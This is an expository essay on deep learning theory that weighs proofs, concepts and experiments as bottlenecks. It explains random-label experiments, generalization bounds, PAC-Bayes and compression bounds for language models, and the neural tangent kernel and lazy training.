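# What has held back deep learning theory: proofs, concepts or experiments

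## What would it mean for a theory to predict what a neural network learns?

Deep learning theory is the attempt to explain mathematically how artificial neural networks learn from data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which an automatic training procedure sets using examples. Chatbots and image generators run on such networks. The theory is as old as machine learning. Researchers first asked which functions a simple network could represent, and later asked when a rule learned from a finite sample carries over to new cases. Modern networks train more easily and make fewer errors on new data than the classical results can guarantee or explain. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory to arrive and propose calling it learning mechanics. But they concede that practitioners still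 rely on methods that came largely from trial and error, and that theory plays little role in their daily work.

Given a description of a large neural network and its training data, nobody can yet predict what the trained network will do. Theorists have made progress toward that goal by proving theorems and measuring regularities. Whether a lack of proofs, concepts or experiments has held them back depends partly on what we want a theory to predict.

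### How training works

A network takes an input, say the pixel values of a photograph, and turns it into an output, say a probability for each of ten labels. Between the two sit one or more hidden layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function, for instance one that replaces negative totals with zero. With one hidden layer and a single output, the whole calculation is

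f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x) + a₂φ(w₂·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x)

where x is the input, φ is the fixed function, and the a's and w's are the weights. The number m of units in the layer is the network's width. The number of layers is its depth. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have hundreds of billions of weights.

Training starts from random weights and a set of examples with known answers, the training data. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer, and the training loss is its average over the training data. Gradient descent lowers that average in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

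new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of examples, and the procedure is then called stochastic gradient descent.

A low training loss proves little, since a lookup table of the training examples would have one too. Engineers therefore hold back test data, examples from the same source that play no part in training, and use the loss on them to estimate how the network would do on fresh data in general. The generalization gap is the difference:

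generalization gap = average loss on fresh data − average loss on training data

When a network has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights can fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) work out which one training picks in a simple case, fitting a curve to noisy points. If the curve has more coefficients than there are points, infinitely many curves pass through all of them. Gradient descent that starts with every coefficient at zero ends at the curve whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. For the family of polynomials in their example, this favors smooth, low-degree curves that use high-degree terms sparingly to absorb the noise. This preference follows from the training rule and the way the curve is written down, without anyone programming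 it in. A training method's tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias.

We can find out what a neural network learns by training it and looking at the result. A theory has to do better, either by giving the answer before training from a description of the network, the data and the training rule, or by giving one answer that covers many networks. As Simon and colleagues point out, the network, the data, the loss and the update rule are all explicit, and an experimenter can record every weight at every step. But the update rule acts on billions of interacting numbers, so its consequences are hard to foresee even when the rule itself fits on one line.

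### Five things a theory might predict

Researchers might want a theory to predict whether training succeeds, how large the generalization gap is, how the loss falls as networks and datasets grow, which features and algorithms form inside the network, or how the network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. These run roughly from easiest to hardest, judged by how much information about the network and its data the theory would need, though engineers' own success at predicting them follows a different order.

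Training succeeds when it reaches a low training loss, and it once seemed doubtful that neural networks could do even this. In classical methods such as linear regression, the loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent provably reaches it. Gradient descent mostly avoids getting stuck in neural networks too, even though a network's loss, pictured as a landscape over all possible weights, is full of dips, plateaus and saddle points that should trap a procedure that only steps downhill. Theorists have proved that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss, or nearly, for certain networks with far more weights than examples, under conditions on the width, the learning rate and the distance between training examples. But networks often do well when those conditions fail, and Lavie and colleagues describe the gap between what theorists can show and what experimenters see as substantial.

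Knowing that training will succeed does not tell us how large the generalization gap will be. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then again after replacing every training label with a random one. Both times the network matched every training label. On test photographs it scored 85.75 per cent after training on the true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on the random ones, about what guessing would give. Whatever makes training succeed was present in both runs, so it cannot explain the difference in test accuracy.

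A useful prediction of the gap therefore has to depend on the data as well as the network. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, list requirements for such a prediction. Among other things, it should change in the right way with the complexity of the data and the number of training examples, reflect differences between network designs and between training algorithms, and come reasonably close to the true error. A method can meet some of these requirements and fail others, so "does theory predict generalization?" rarely has a yes-or-no answer.

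For large networks of a given design, the test loss falls as a power law in the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation. If the loss is proportional to D^(−α), where D is the amount of data, each doubling of D multiplies the loss by 2^(−α), a reduction of about 7 per cent when α = 0.1. Engineers estimate the exponent α from small training runs and extrapolate to large ones. These forecasts are valuable, but they depend on measuring α, and according to Simon and colleagues no framework can reliably predict it in advance from the data and the network design in realistic settings. Rigorous derivations of scaling laws exist for linear regression, for some simplified networks and, very recently, for shallow networks that learn features. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of progress and open problems, notes that none of these derivations covers the transformer,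 the design used for language models and the one for which researchers first documented the laws.

All the quantities so far are averages. Two networks can have the same average loss but compute their answers differently, and for many purposes how they compute them is what matters. Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that the hidden units represent, such as an edge in a photograph, and an algorithm is a procedure that the network carries out on its features. The field has no agreed formal definition of a feature. The blog post *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* gives a good reason to care about what the average leaves out. It contrasts fitting a curve with teaching a student to differentiate. The student gets better at the exercises but also forms internal representations that help with other problems. Similarly, engineers can train a network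 to fill in missing parts of unlabeled images, then find that a very simple classifier on top of its hidden layers can sort the images into classes. A theory that predicted only the loss on the training task would miss most of what the network learned.

The hardest thing to predict is learned behaviour, meaning what a trained network does on particular inputs, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. The generalization gap doesn't help with these unfamiliar inputs because it is defined for fresh examples from the same source as the training data, and users of a deployed system may supply other kinds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of the theory, still lists guarantees for shifted data that match the failures of deployed models as an open problem. It also lists the need for a mathematically precise link between the tools that look inside networks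 and predictions about what the networks will do. These problems are connected because understanding the algorithm inside a network is the most plausible way to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar cases, though perhaps not the only way.

Theorists do not always aim this high, and some say so. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) asks what a theory should do about the surprisingly intricate text that language models write. The notes then turn to scaling laws and the curve of test error against model size, which both describe averages and for which a quantitative theory looks more feasible.

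### Proofs, concepts and experiments

A proof derives consequences from stated assumptions, either through a formal theorem or an exact calculation. When theorists lack a proof, they know what they want to show but cannot derive it.

A concept supplies the right quantities, definitions and questions. Simon and colleagues give the example of atoms. Once chemists and physicists knew that matter consists of atoms, they could ask practical questions that had made little sense before. A new concept does not have to improve predictions immediately. The post on deep learning and statistics notes that Copernicus's first model of the planets, with circular orbits around the sun, was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which had many adjustable parts. But Kepler could replace the circles with ellipses, and Newton could explain the ellipses by gravity. Choosing a better thing to predict is also a conceptual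 advance.

An experiment finds regularities and tests predictions. Scaling laws came from experiments, and so did the surprise about random labels.

An ingredient (proofs, concepts or experiments) was the bottleneck for a research programme if supplying it, with the other two unchanged, would have moved the programme to the next target. Suppose, for example, that a group trains small networks to add three-digit numbers, can predict their average error, and now wants to predict how they will do on five-digit numbers. The group has found a quantity c, computable from the weights, that distinguishes networks that carry digits properly from networks that rely on tricks specific to three-digit sums. It also has an equation for how c grows during training that matches every run so far, but nobody can solve the equation to find how many training sums a network needs before it starts to carry. The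 bottleneck here is a proof, because a derivation of that number would give the group its prediction without any new concept or experiment.

In another version of the story, the group has two solved equations that rest on different assumptions. One gives the number as 2,000 sums and the other as 20,000, and no one has trained the networks to find out which is right. A week of training runs would decide between them, so the bottleneck is an experiment. In a third version, the group has thousands of trained networks and a machine that can prove any provable statement, but no c. The group records only average error on three-digit sums, which is similar for both kinds of network. Here the bottleneck is a concept, because more runs of the same sort wouldn't help and the machine has no statement to prove until someone thinks of c.

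The same group could pass through all three conditions within a few years. It might first discover by experiment that networks with equal test error perform differently on five-digit sums, which nobody had thought to check. It would then have to find c before it had an equation to solve. A research programme can lack different things at different stages, so a verdict on what it lacks has to specify the stage.

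The test has two weaknesses. First, nobody can observe what would have happened if a research programme had received the proof, concept or experiment it lacked, so the evidence has to come from cases where a programme did receive one and either advanced or did not. Second, the three are not independent, because a failed proof can expose a bad definition and a plot can suggest a new quantity.

The diagnosis matters more than it did a few years ago because AI systems have made proofs much cheaper. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on long-standing open problems and put the cost of the model output needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, which he had developed with the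 company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. The check was this fast partly because Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, already contained an exact statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Understanding has come more slowly. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the Fields medallist James Maynard's observation that no human yet fully understands the proof, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* described mathematicians' complaints about a flood of nearly impenetrable papers from AI laboratories. Deep learning theorists stand to gain a great deal from such systems if they have had exact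 statements that they could not prove, but much less if they have lacked the statements.

Most of the evidence comes from four programmes. Work on generalization bounds tries to prove upper limits on a network's error on new data. In one branch, PAC-Bayes, the limit depends on how far training moves a probability distribution over networks from one chosen before anyone saw the data. The neural tangent kernel programme studies very wide networks that behave during training like linear functions of their weights, so a fixed measure of similarity between inputs governs what they learn. Mean-field theory also takes the width to infinity, but it tracks the distribution of all the units and allows the hidden layers to change. Singular learning theory measures a network's complexity by how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the tolerated loss falls.

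## Why did bounds on test error not explain why trained networks generalize?

A generalization bound is a proven limit on a network's test error that theorists compute from the training run alone. It is usually the training error plus a penalty, which grows with some measure of the network's complexity and shrinks as the number n of training examples rises. Because the training examples may be unrepresentative by chance, the guarantee fails with a small probability δ, which the theorist chooses and usually sets at 5 per cent. Theorists also wanted the bounds to help explain generalization. If the penalty were small for networks that generalize and large for those that don't, the complexity measure behind it would be a good candidate for the explanation.

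The penalty is easiest to understand for a single function that someone fixes before looking at the data. Its error on n random examples then estimates its true error, as a poll estimates an election result. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the estimate is too low by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). With 50,000 examples, the chance that it is too low by more than one percentage point is less than 1 in 20,000.

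Training spoils this argument, because the computer chooses the function after seeing the examples and favors functions that happen to do well on them. The classical repair is uniform convergence, which asks for a t that works for every function the network could compute, and so covers whichever one training picks. For M functions the failure probabilities add up to at most M·exp(−2nt²). Setting that sum equal to δ gives

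test error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Networks with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, so theorists replaced ln M with measures of how flexible the whole set is. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the set can label yes or no in every possible combination. The Rademacher complexity is how closely, on average, the best function in the set matches random labels of +1 and −1. Both measure the capacity to fit noise. A set that can match every random labeling has a Rademacher complexity of 1. The bound includes twice this value, so the limit on the error exceeds 100 per cent. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is no better than the trivial limit of 100 per cent.

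Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training photographs of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 weights, and the networks they trained had more than a million. But they chose the weights in the proof by hand, and gradient descent might never find such functions. If so, a bound would need to cover only the functions that gradient descent can find, which would be a much smaller set than everything the network can compute.

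### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training several networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. They used the network described earlier (a small version of a design called Inception), a second image network called AlexNet, and plain networks with one and three hidden layers. In some runs they replaced each label with a random class with probability p, and varied p from 0 to 1. In others they kept the labels but changed the images. They shuffled the pixels, using either the same permutation for every image or a different one for each, or they replaced the images with Gaussian noise. They used the same training settings as for the true data.

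With fully random labels, every network design still matched more than 99 per cent of the training set. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that training on random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on the true ones. As p rose, the test error climbed steadily toward 90 per cent, the error rate for guessing among ten classes, so at intermediate levels the networks were learning from the remaining signal while also memorizing the noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.20 per cent of random labels without retuning. Its test accuracy was 0.11 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

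Zhang and colleagues found that regularization, the precautions engineers take against memorization, helps networks generalize but doesn't explain why they do. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout switches off random units during training, and data augmentation adds altered copies of the images. With all of these off, test accuracy on ImageNet with true labels fell from 77.84 to 59.80 per cent, still about 600 times the rate for guessing. With weight decay and dropout on, the network was still complex enough to match 91.18 per cent of the random ImageNet labels. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

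If the penalty in a bound depends only on the network's design and the training rule, it is the same for true and random labels, because the same design and rule were used for both. A valid bound must hold for the random labels, where the small Inception network's gap between training and test error was about 90 percentage points. The penalty must therefore be at least that large for the true labels too, where the actual gap was 14 points. This argument applies to bounds based on VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. It also applies to those based on uniform stability, which limits how much the outcome of training can change when one example changes, because the standard form of uniform stability must hold whatever the labels are.

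Gradient descent also isn't limited to a small, simple set of functions. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, such a limit would keep training and test error close together on any data. On random labels, however, the training error was close to zero, while the test error has to be high. The explanation for the good test accuracy must therefore involve how the labels relate to the images.

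The LessWrong post says this result arguably killed classical deep learning theory, though its author calls that a bit of an exaggeration. A commenter questioned why the result mattered so much, since newer approaches such as the neural tangent kernel have their own explanations of generalization. The author replied that theory deserves more investment, but that the classical approaches are unlikely to work.

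### Bounds that use the trained weights

After 2016 theorists turned to penalties computed from the trained weights, such as their overall size or their distance from the random starting point. These can differ between true and random labels, so the argument above does not rule them out. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a different problem. They trained five-layer networks on training sets of different sizes, n, from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but two prominent bounds grew at least as fast as n^(0.68). Doubling the data cut the error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by 60 per cent or more. The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting point when there were more examples to fit. The problem was less severe when each training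 step used a larger batch of examples. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports no strong evidence that the bounds fail because of how confident networks are near their training examples in particular, and attributes the failure to uniform convergence itself.

Nagarajan and Kolter argue against uniform convergence with an example that can be worked out by hand. Each of the n training inputs has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is a random Gaussian vector with far more than n coordinates, scaled so that its squared length is about 32. The classifier outputs the sign of the dot product of its weights and the input. After one gradient step from zero on the training data, the signal weights are 2nu, and the noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors,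 each multiplied by its label.

On a fresh input, the signal contributes 2nu · 2yu = 4y. A fresh noise vector is almost perpendicular to every noise vector in the training set, so it adds very little, and the classifier gets the label right. On a training input, the weights contain a copy of the input's own noise vector, so the noise adds about 32y, for a total of 36y. If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set but keep the signals and labels the same, the output on each example becomes 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

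The reversed training set was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound lets the theorist set aside a fraction δ of unlucky training sets, but the same ones must be set aside for all classifiers. If δ is 5 per cent, then in at least 90 per cent of draws neither the training set nor its reversed version is set aside. The classifier trained on the original has a true error near zero but an error of 100 per cent on the reversed set. The bound has to allow for that difference because it covers every classifier considered on every remaining training set, so it can be no lower than about 100 per cent. The argument still works even if the bound covers only the classifiers that gradient descent produces, all of which have a test error near zero.

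Nagarajan and Kolter also found the effect in a neural network. They trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. Its test error fell at a normal rate as the training set grew to about 65,000 points. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of these points, although the new set was as typical a sample as the original. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points. The irregularities almost never affect a fresh input, but uniform convergence bounds have to account for them.

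Their result covers bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and related measures, because these limit the difference between training and true error in both directions. It wouldn't cover a bound that limited only how far true error can exceed training error, but they know of no existing technique that gives such a one-sided bound. The result also doesn't apply to networks compressed or otherwise modified after training, the source of most later progress. They leave open whether uniform convergence works with explicit regularization.

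### PAC-Bayes and description length

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the size of the set with a preference among its members. Before seeing the data, the theorist fixes a probability distribution P over networks. After training, the theorist picks a second distribution Q, for instance a cloud of small random perturbations around the trained weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, a network drawn at random from Q satisfies, on average,

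test error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1))

Here KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over Q of ln(Q/P). It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on networks that are improbable under P. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

With 60,000 training examples, the size of MNIST, and 95 per cent confidence, ln(n/δ) is about 14 and 2n − 1 is 119,999. A divergence of 5,000 nats then gives a penalty of √(5,016/119,999), or about 0.20, so a network with 2 per cent training error is guaranteed a test error of at most about 22 per cent. To keep the penalty near 0.20, everything that training adds to the prior has to fit into about 900 bytes. A divergence of 500,000 nats gives a penalty of about 2.04, which makes the bound vacuous. The bound stops being useful at about 120,000 nats, where the penalty reaches 1.

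Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first well-known bounds of this kind for neural networks in 2017. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports that the bounds were non-vacuous for networks trained on MNIST but vacuous after Dziugaite and Roy added noise to the data, the distinction that VC dimension cannot make. But the guarantee was for a network with random perturbations. Theorists can convert such a bound into one for the single trained network, but then Nagarajan and Kolter's argument applies again. In their linear example, one standard conversion gives a bound of at least about 22 percentage points on a gap between training and test error that is actually close to zero.

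A simpler bound works with one network instead of a distribution. In the derivation for M functions, each function received an equal share of the allowed failure probability δ. The theorist can instead give larger shares to functions with short descriptions, as long as the shares add up to no more than δ. If a function with an L-bit description gets the share 2^(−L)δ, the bound becomes

test error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

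This is a countable-hypothesis bound, and L can be the size of the file that stores the network. The penalty now depends on the data through L. For almost any choice of 50,000 random labels from ten classes, a file that reproduces them must contain about 166,000 bits, which makes the penalty 1.07. No training method can avoid this, because running the network on the photographs recovers the labels. True labels are partly predictable from the photographs, so a network that fits them can be stored in a much smaller file.

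These bounds are useful only if the stored network is tiny. A penalty below 1 on CIFAR-10 requires a file of less than about 18 kilobytes, while 1.65 million weights at standard precision take up 6.6 megabytes. Researchers therefore restrict training to a small number of directions in the space of weights, or round the weights coarsely, and bound the error of the resulting network. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues got the guaranteed error on CIFAR-10 down to 16.6 per cent in 2022, for a model with millions of weights. In the linear example, the noise weights are random numbers with no short description, so the bound for the trained classifier is poor even though the classifier almost never errs. Deleting those weights gives a good bound, but for a different classifier from the one that was trained.

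Lotfi and colleagues then combined two compression methods in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) and obtained non-vacuous bounds for language models with more than 800 million weights. The bounds improved as the models grew, so more weights need not mean a worse guarantee. But because the words in a document depend on one another, whole documents had to serve as the independent examples, and a language model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues say in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that the necessary compression, more than a hundredfold, severely impairs the model.

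Finzi and colleagues use individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts one at a time. To allow for the dependence between tokens, they hold each context fixed and ask how well the model would predict a fresh next token there. When computing power is split optimally between model size and data, there are about 20 training tokens per weight. Storing each weight in 3 bits then takes about 0.1 nats per training token, whatever the model's size.

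They add up the terms for a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

| Term in the bound | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Description length × loss from uniform guessing | 1.22 |
| Variation of the loss between tokens | 0.03 |
| Mixing in a little guessing, to cap the worst loss | 0.47 |
| Rounding the weights to 3 bits | 0.10 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss in this example is about 2 nats per token, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most about 3.8. Guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 11, so the bound is clearly non-vacuous. It is also loose, since Finzi and colleagues note that the real gap in language models tends to be extremely small compared with the rest of the loss. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to being uncertain among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to about 45. The bound gets tighter with model size in Pythia, a family of open models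 with 70 million to 12 billion weights, because the variation term and the loss added by rounding both shrink. However, the bound concerns new continuations of contexts that were in the training text, and users mostly supply new contexts.

### Can any bound be tight?

Whether better proofs could close the remaining gap between bounds and true error depends on what information the bounds use. Jiang and colleagues compared more than a dozen bounds experimentally in 2020. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) reports that they found none that was uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every training algorithm and every source of data. It then proves that when networks are large relative to their data, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained function can be uniformly tight.

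A small example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose that all inputs come from a fixed pool of images, that the network can fit any labels on the pool, and that the training set covers half of it. Training returns a function h that fits this half perfectly. In one case, the labels on the unseen half agree with h, so its true error is zero. In another, those labels are coin flips, so h gets half of the unseen images wrong and its true error is one-quarter. The training set and h are identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only those two gives the same number. The best estimate is one-eighth, which is off by one-eighth in either case. Gastpar and colleagues show that failures of this size affect about half of all combinations of algorithm and data source in their setting.

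Letting the formula depend on the training algorithm is of limited help. An algorithm that learns one family of functions well can fail on other data sources that produce similar training sets. One example is the family of parity functions, which depend on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. For algorithms that learn a suitable part of this family, no bound can reliably come within 25 percentage points of the true error across the whole family.

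This result may not fully apply to real photographs, because half of the difficulty in the image example comes from a world in which labels are assigned by coin flip. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that one may reasonably reject uniform tightness as a goal and check only whether a bound is tight for the network at hand. They advise stating which data sources or training algorithms a bound is meant for. Theorists would then have to describe natural data rather than prove a sharper inequality.

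### Wilson's reply

Wilson argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization, because PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds are decades old and already cover the supposed anomalies. He adds that the anomalies also occur in models other than neural networks. He fits a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that doubles with each power of x. It gives a smooth curve on data with a simple pattern and passes through every point when the data are pure noise. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that involves no neural network, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results with partly random labels. He makes a similar case about double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow. These models all combine a flexible set of functions with a preference for simple ones, which he calls a soft inductive bias.

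Wilson is right on the narrow point. Zhang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which these enormous networks are simple. Description length is such a measure, and it separates true labels from random ones. Wilson also rejects the complaint that the good bounds apply only to unrealistically compressed networks, because compressed image networks often perform nearly as well as the originals. That reply is less convincing for the early language-model bounds, whose compression Finzi and colleagues, including Wilson, called crippling, although the newer bounds no longer need it.

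But a valid, non-vacuous bound does not identify which function the network has learned. Wilson computes the bound from a trained network's training error and the size of its stored file, so two networks that match on both get the same bound, whatever they compute. Even perfect knowledge of the test error wouldn't identify the function, since two image classifiers that each err on 10 per cent of inputs can disagree on as many as 20 per cent. Like the generalization gap, the bound also covers only fresh data from the same source as the training data.

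In practice, it is easier to certify a network's error with a held-out test set than with a generalization bound. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit only about 1.2 percentage points above the measured test error, at 95 per cent confidence. Gastpar and colleagues rightly object that a test set gives little insight into why a method works, so the case for a bound has to rest on what it explains. But the bound shows only that if training finds a function that fits the data and has a short description, that function will generalize. It doesn't explain why training finds such functions, which depends on the network and the data.

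Wilson cites an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues drew weights at random until they found a setting with low training loss. The resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones, which suggests that simple functions occupy most of the volume of good weight settings and that gradient descent needn't do anything special to find them. But Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased toward compressible functions. He also lists representation learning among the things that really set neural networks apart, and says it's not entirely clear why they are so efficient at it.

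The programme has lacked different things at different times. In 2016 it lacked an experiment. The PAC-Bayes framework had existed since the 1990s, and Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels showed why something like it was necessary. The programme then needed proofs, which researchers supplied between 2017 and 2025, extending the bounds from handwritten digits to language models with billions of weights. If proofs had been the bottleneck for predicting what networks learn, this progress should have brought that goal closer, but it only tightened the limits on average error. A proof that lowered the guarantee on CIFAR-10 from 16.6 per cent to 8 would only tighten them further. The programme now lacks a concept, some property of the data and the training method that anyone could compute before training and that would distinguish between functions with the same average error.

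## Why did the neural tangent kernel describe networks that do not learn features?

A generalization bound limits the error of a trained network. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) went much further for infinitely wide networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Using only the network's design and training examples, they could write down the function that training produces, including its outputs on new inputs, apart from some randomness due to the starting weights. But the hidden units in this limit keep their random initial features, whereas the features in networks that engineers use change during training.

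### From a network to a kernel

Training adjusts the weights, so the first step is to work out what a small adjustment does to the output. Write w₀ for the starting weights and g(x) for the gradient of the output on input x (not of the loss, as in gradient descent). For weights w close to w₀,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + g(x)·(w − w₀)

The right-hand side is linear in the weights. It can still be a complicated function of x, because g(x) can be.

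Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors on n training examples. A step of gradient descent then changes the weights by −η times the sum of the terms (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)g(xᵢ), where yᵢ is the correct answer for example xᵢ. Putting this into the linear formula gives the change in the output on any input x:

change in f(x) = −η[K(x, x₁)(f(x₁) − y₁) + … + K(x, xₙ)(f(xₙ) − yₙ)]

where K(x, x′) = g(x)·g(x′). This K is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It is a measure of similarity between inputs. If K(x, x₁) is large, correcting an error on x₁ also changes the output on x a great deal, and if it is zero, the correction leaves x alone. The weights no longer appear in the formula, so as long as K stays fixed a theorist can follow the outputs without tracking the weights at all.

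For the training examples, the formula means that each step replaces r, the list of their n errors, with r − ηKr, where K now denotes the n-by-n table of similarities between those examples. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K only rescales, and its eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. Each step multiplies that pattern by 1 − ηλ, so after t small steps the fraction left is about exp(−ηλt).

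Two training examples that look nearly alike might each have a similarity of 5.05 with themselves and 4.95 with each other. The table then has eigenvalues of 10 for the pattern in which both errors are equal and 0.1 for the pattern in which they are opposite. By the time ηt reaches 1, only 0.005 per cent of the first pattern remains, but 90 per cent of the second does. If the correct answers are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0, the outputs are then about 0.55 and 0.45. Their average is almost exactly right, but the network still barely distinguishes the two examples.

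Real data show a similar spread. For 512 handwritten digits from MNIST, Jacot and colleagues estimated the largest eigenvalue at 0.0457 and the next at 0.00108, so the second pattern takes about 42 times as long to learn as the first. They suggest that stopping training early can help because the slow patterns are often the noisy ones.

When training has removed all the errors, a network that started with zero output computes

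f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ)

with the coefficients c = K⁻¹y that make the formula reproduce every training answer. This is kernel regression, an established statistical method. The output on a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples.

All of this follows from the linear formula, which holds briefly for almost any network. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width it holds throughout training. A finite network's kernel is random because its starting weights are, but as the hidden layers widen, the kernel settles to a fixed function and stays the same during training. Their proof took the layers to infinite width one at a time and covered only a finite training time. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) removed both restrictions by proving that, with high probability, a network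 of large but finite width, trained to the end, gives nearly the same answer as kernel regression on any given test input.

### Why the features freeze

The limit depends on how the output scales with width. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, the NTK setting divides the sum over the units by √m:

f(x) = (1/√m)[a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₘφ(wₘ·x)]

At the start the a's have random signs, so most of the sum cancels and the output has a size of about 1. Suppose training also has to change the output by about 1. Changing one unit's response by δ changes the output by roughly δ/√m. But gradient descent changes all m units in directions that help, so the changes add up to about m × δ/√m = √m·δ. For a total of 1, each unit needs to move by only δ = 1/√m, which is 10 per cent at width 100 and 1 per cent at width 10,000.

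The same arithmetic explains why the linear formula becomes exact as the width m grows. The formula's leading error comes from the curvature of φ and is about δ²/√m per unit, or √m·δ² summed over all m units. With δ = 1/√m, the total is about 1/√m, which goes to zero as m grows.

A very wide network can fit its training data without any hidden unit changing noticeably, so its features after training are essentially the random ones it started with. The kernel depends on the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the spread of its starting weights, but not on the task, so it is the same function whether the labels mark dogs and horses or are random.

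*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a forum post from 2026, calls this line of work beautiful but "definitely not how neural networks learn". The verdict is fair. The post also claims that only the last layer's weights move noticeably, but Jacot and colleagues remark that the individual changes in the hidden layers shrink with width while their combined effect remains significant. Their formula for the kernel has a separate term for the lower layers' contribution. The lower layers therefore help to fit the data, but without forming new features.

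### Laziness at finite width

A model can behave like its linear approximation without being infinitely wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, multiplied a model's output by a constant α and showed that almost any smooth model behaves this way if α is large and the output starts at zero. When α is 1,000, changing the unscaled output by 0.001 changes the scaled output by 1, so the weights hardly have to move. They called this lazy training. Over a fixed training time, both the distance the weights move and the gap between the model's output and that of its linear approximation are proportional to 1/α.

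Wide networks are a special case because dividing a sum over m units by √m is the same as multiplying their average by √m, so a network of width 10,000 in the NTK setting has a built-in α of 100. A narrow network can also be lazy, but it may then stop at a poor solution because the linear approximation has too few parameters to fit the data.

Chizat and colleagues give a rough test for laziness with squared error. Training will be lazy if the distance between the starting output and the target, multiplied by the curvature of the output as a function of the weights, is much less than the square of the size of the output's gradient.

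"On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" tests how lazy training affects test error, using data generated by a small "teacher" network with three hidden units and larger networks trained to imitate it. With small starting weights, the larger networks' hidden units turned toward the directions of the teacher's three units. With large starting weights, which have the same effect as a large output scale α, the units barely moved but the networks still fitted the training data. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 training points and 50 hidden units, the test error rose with the size of the starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear approximation.

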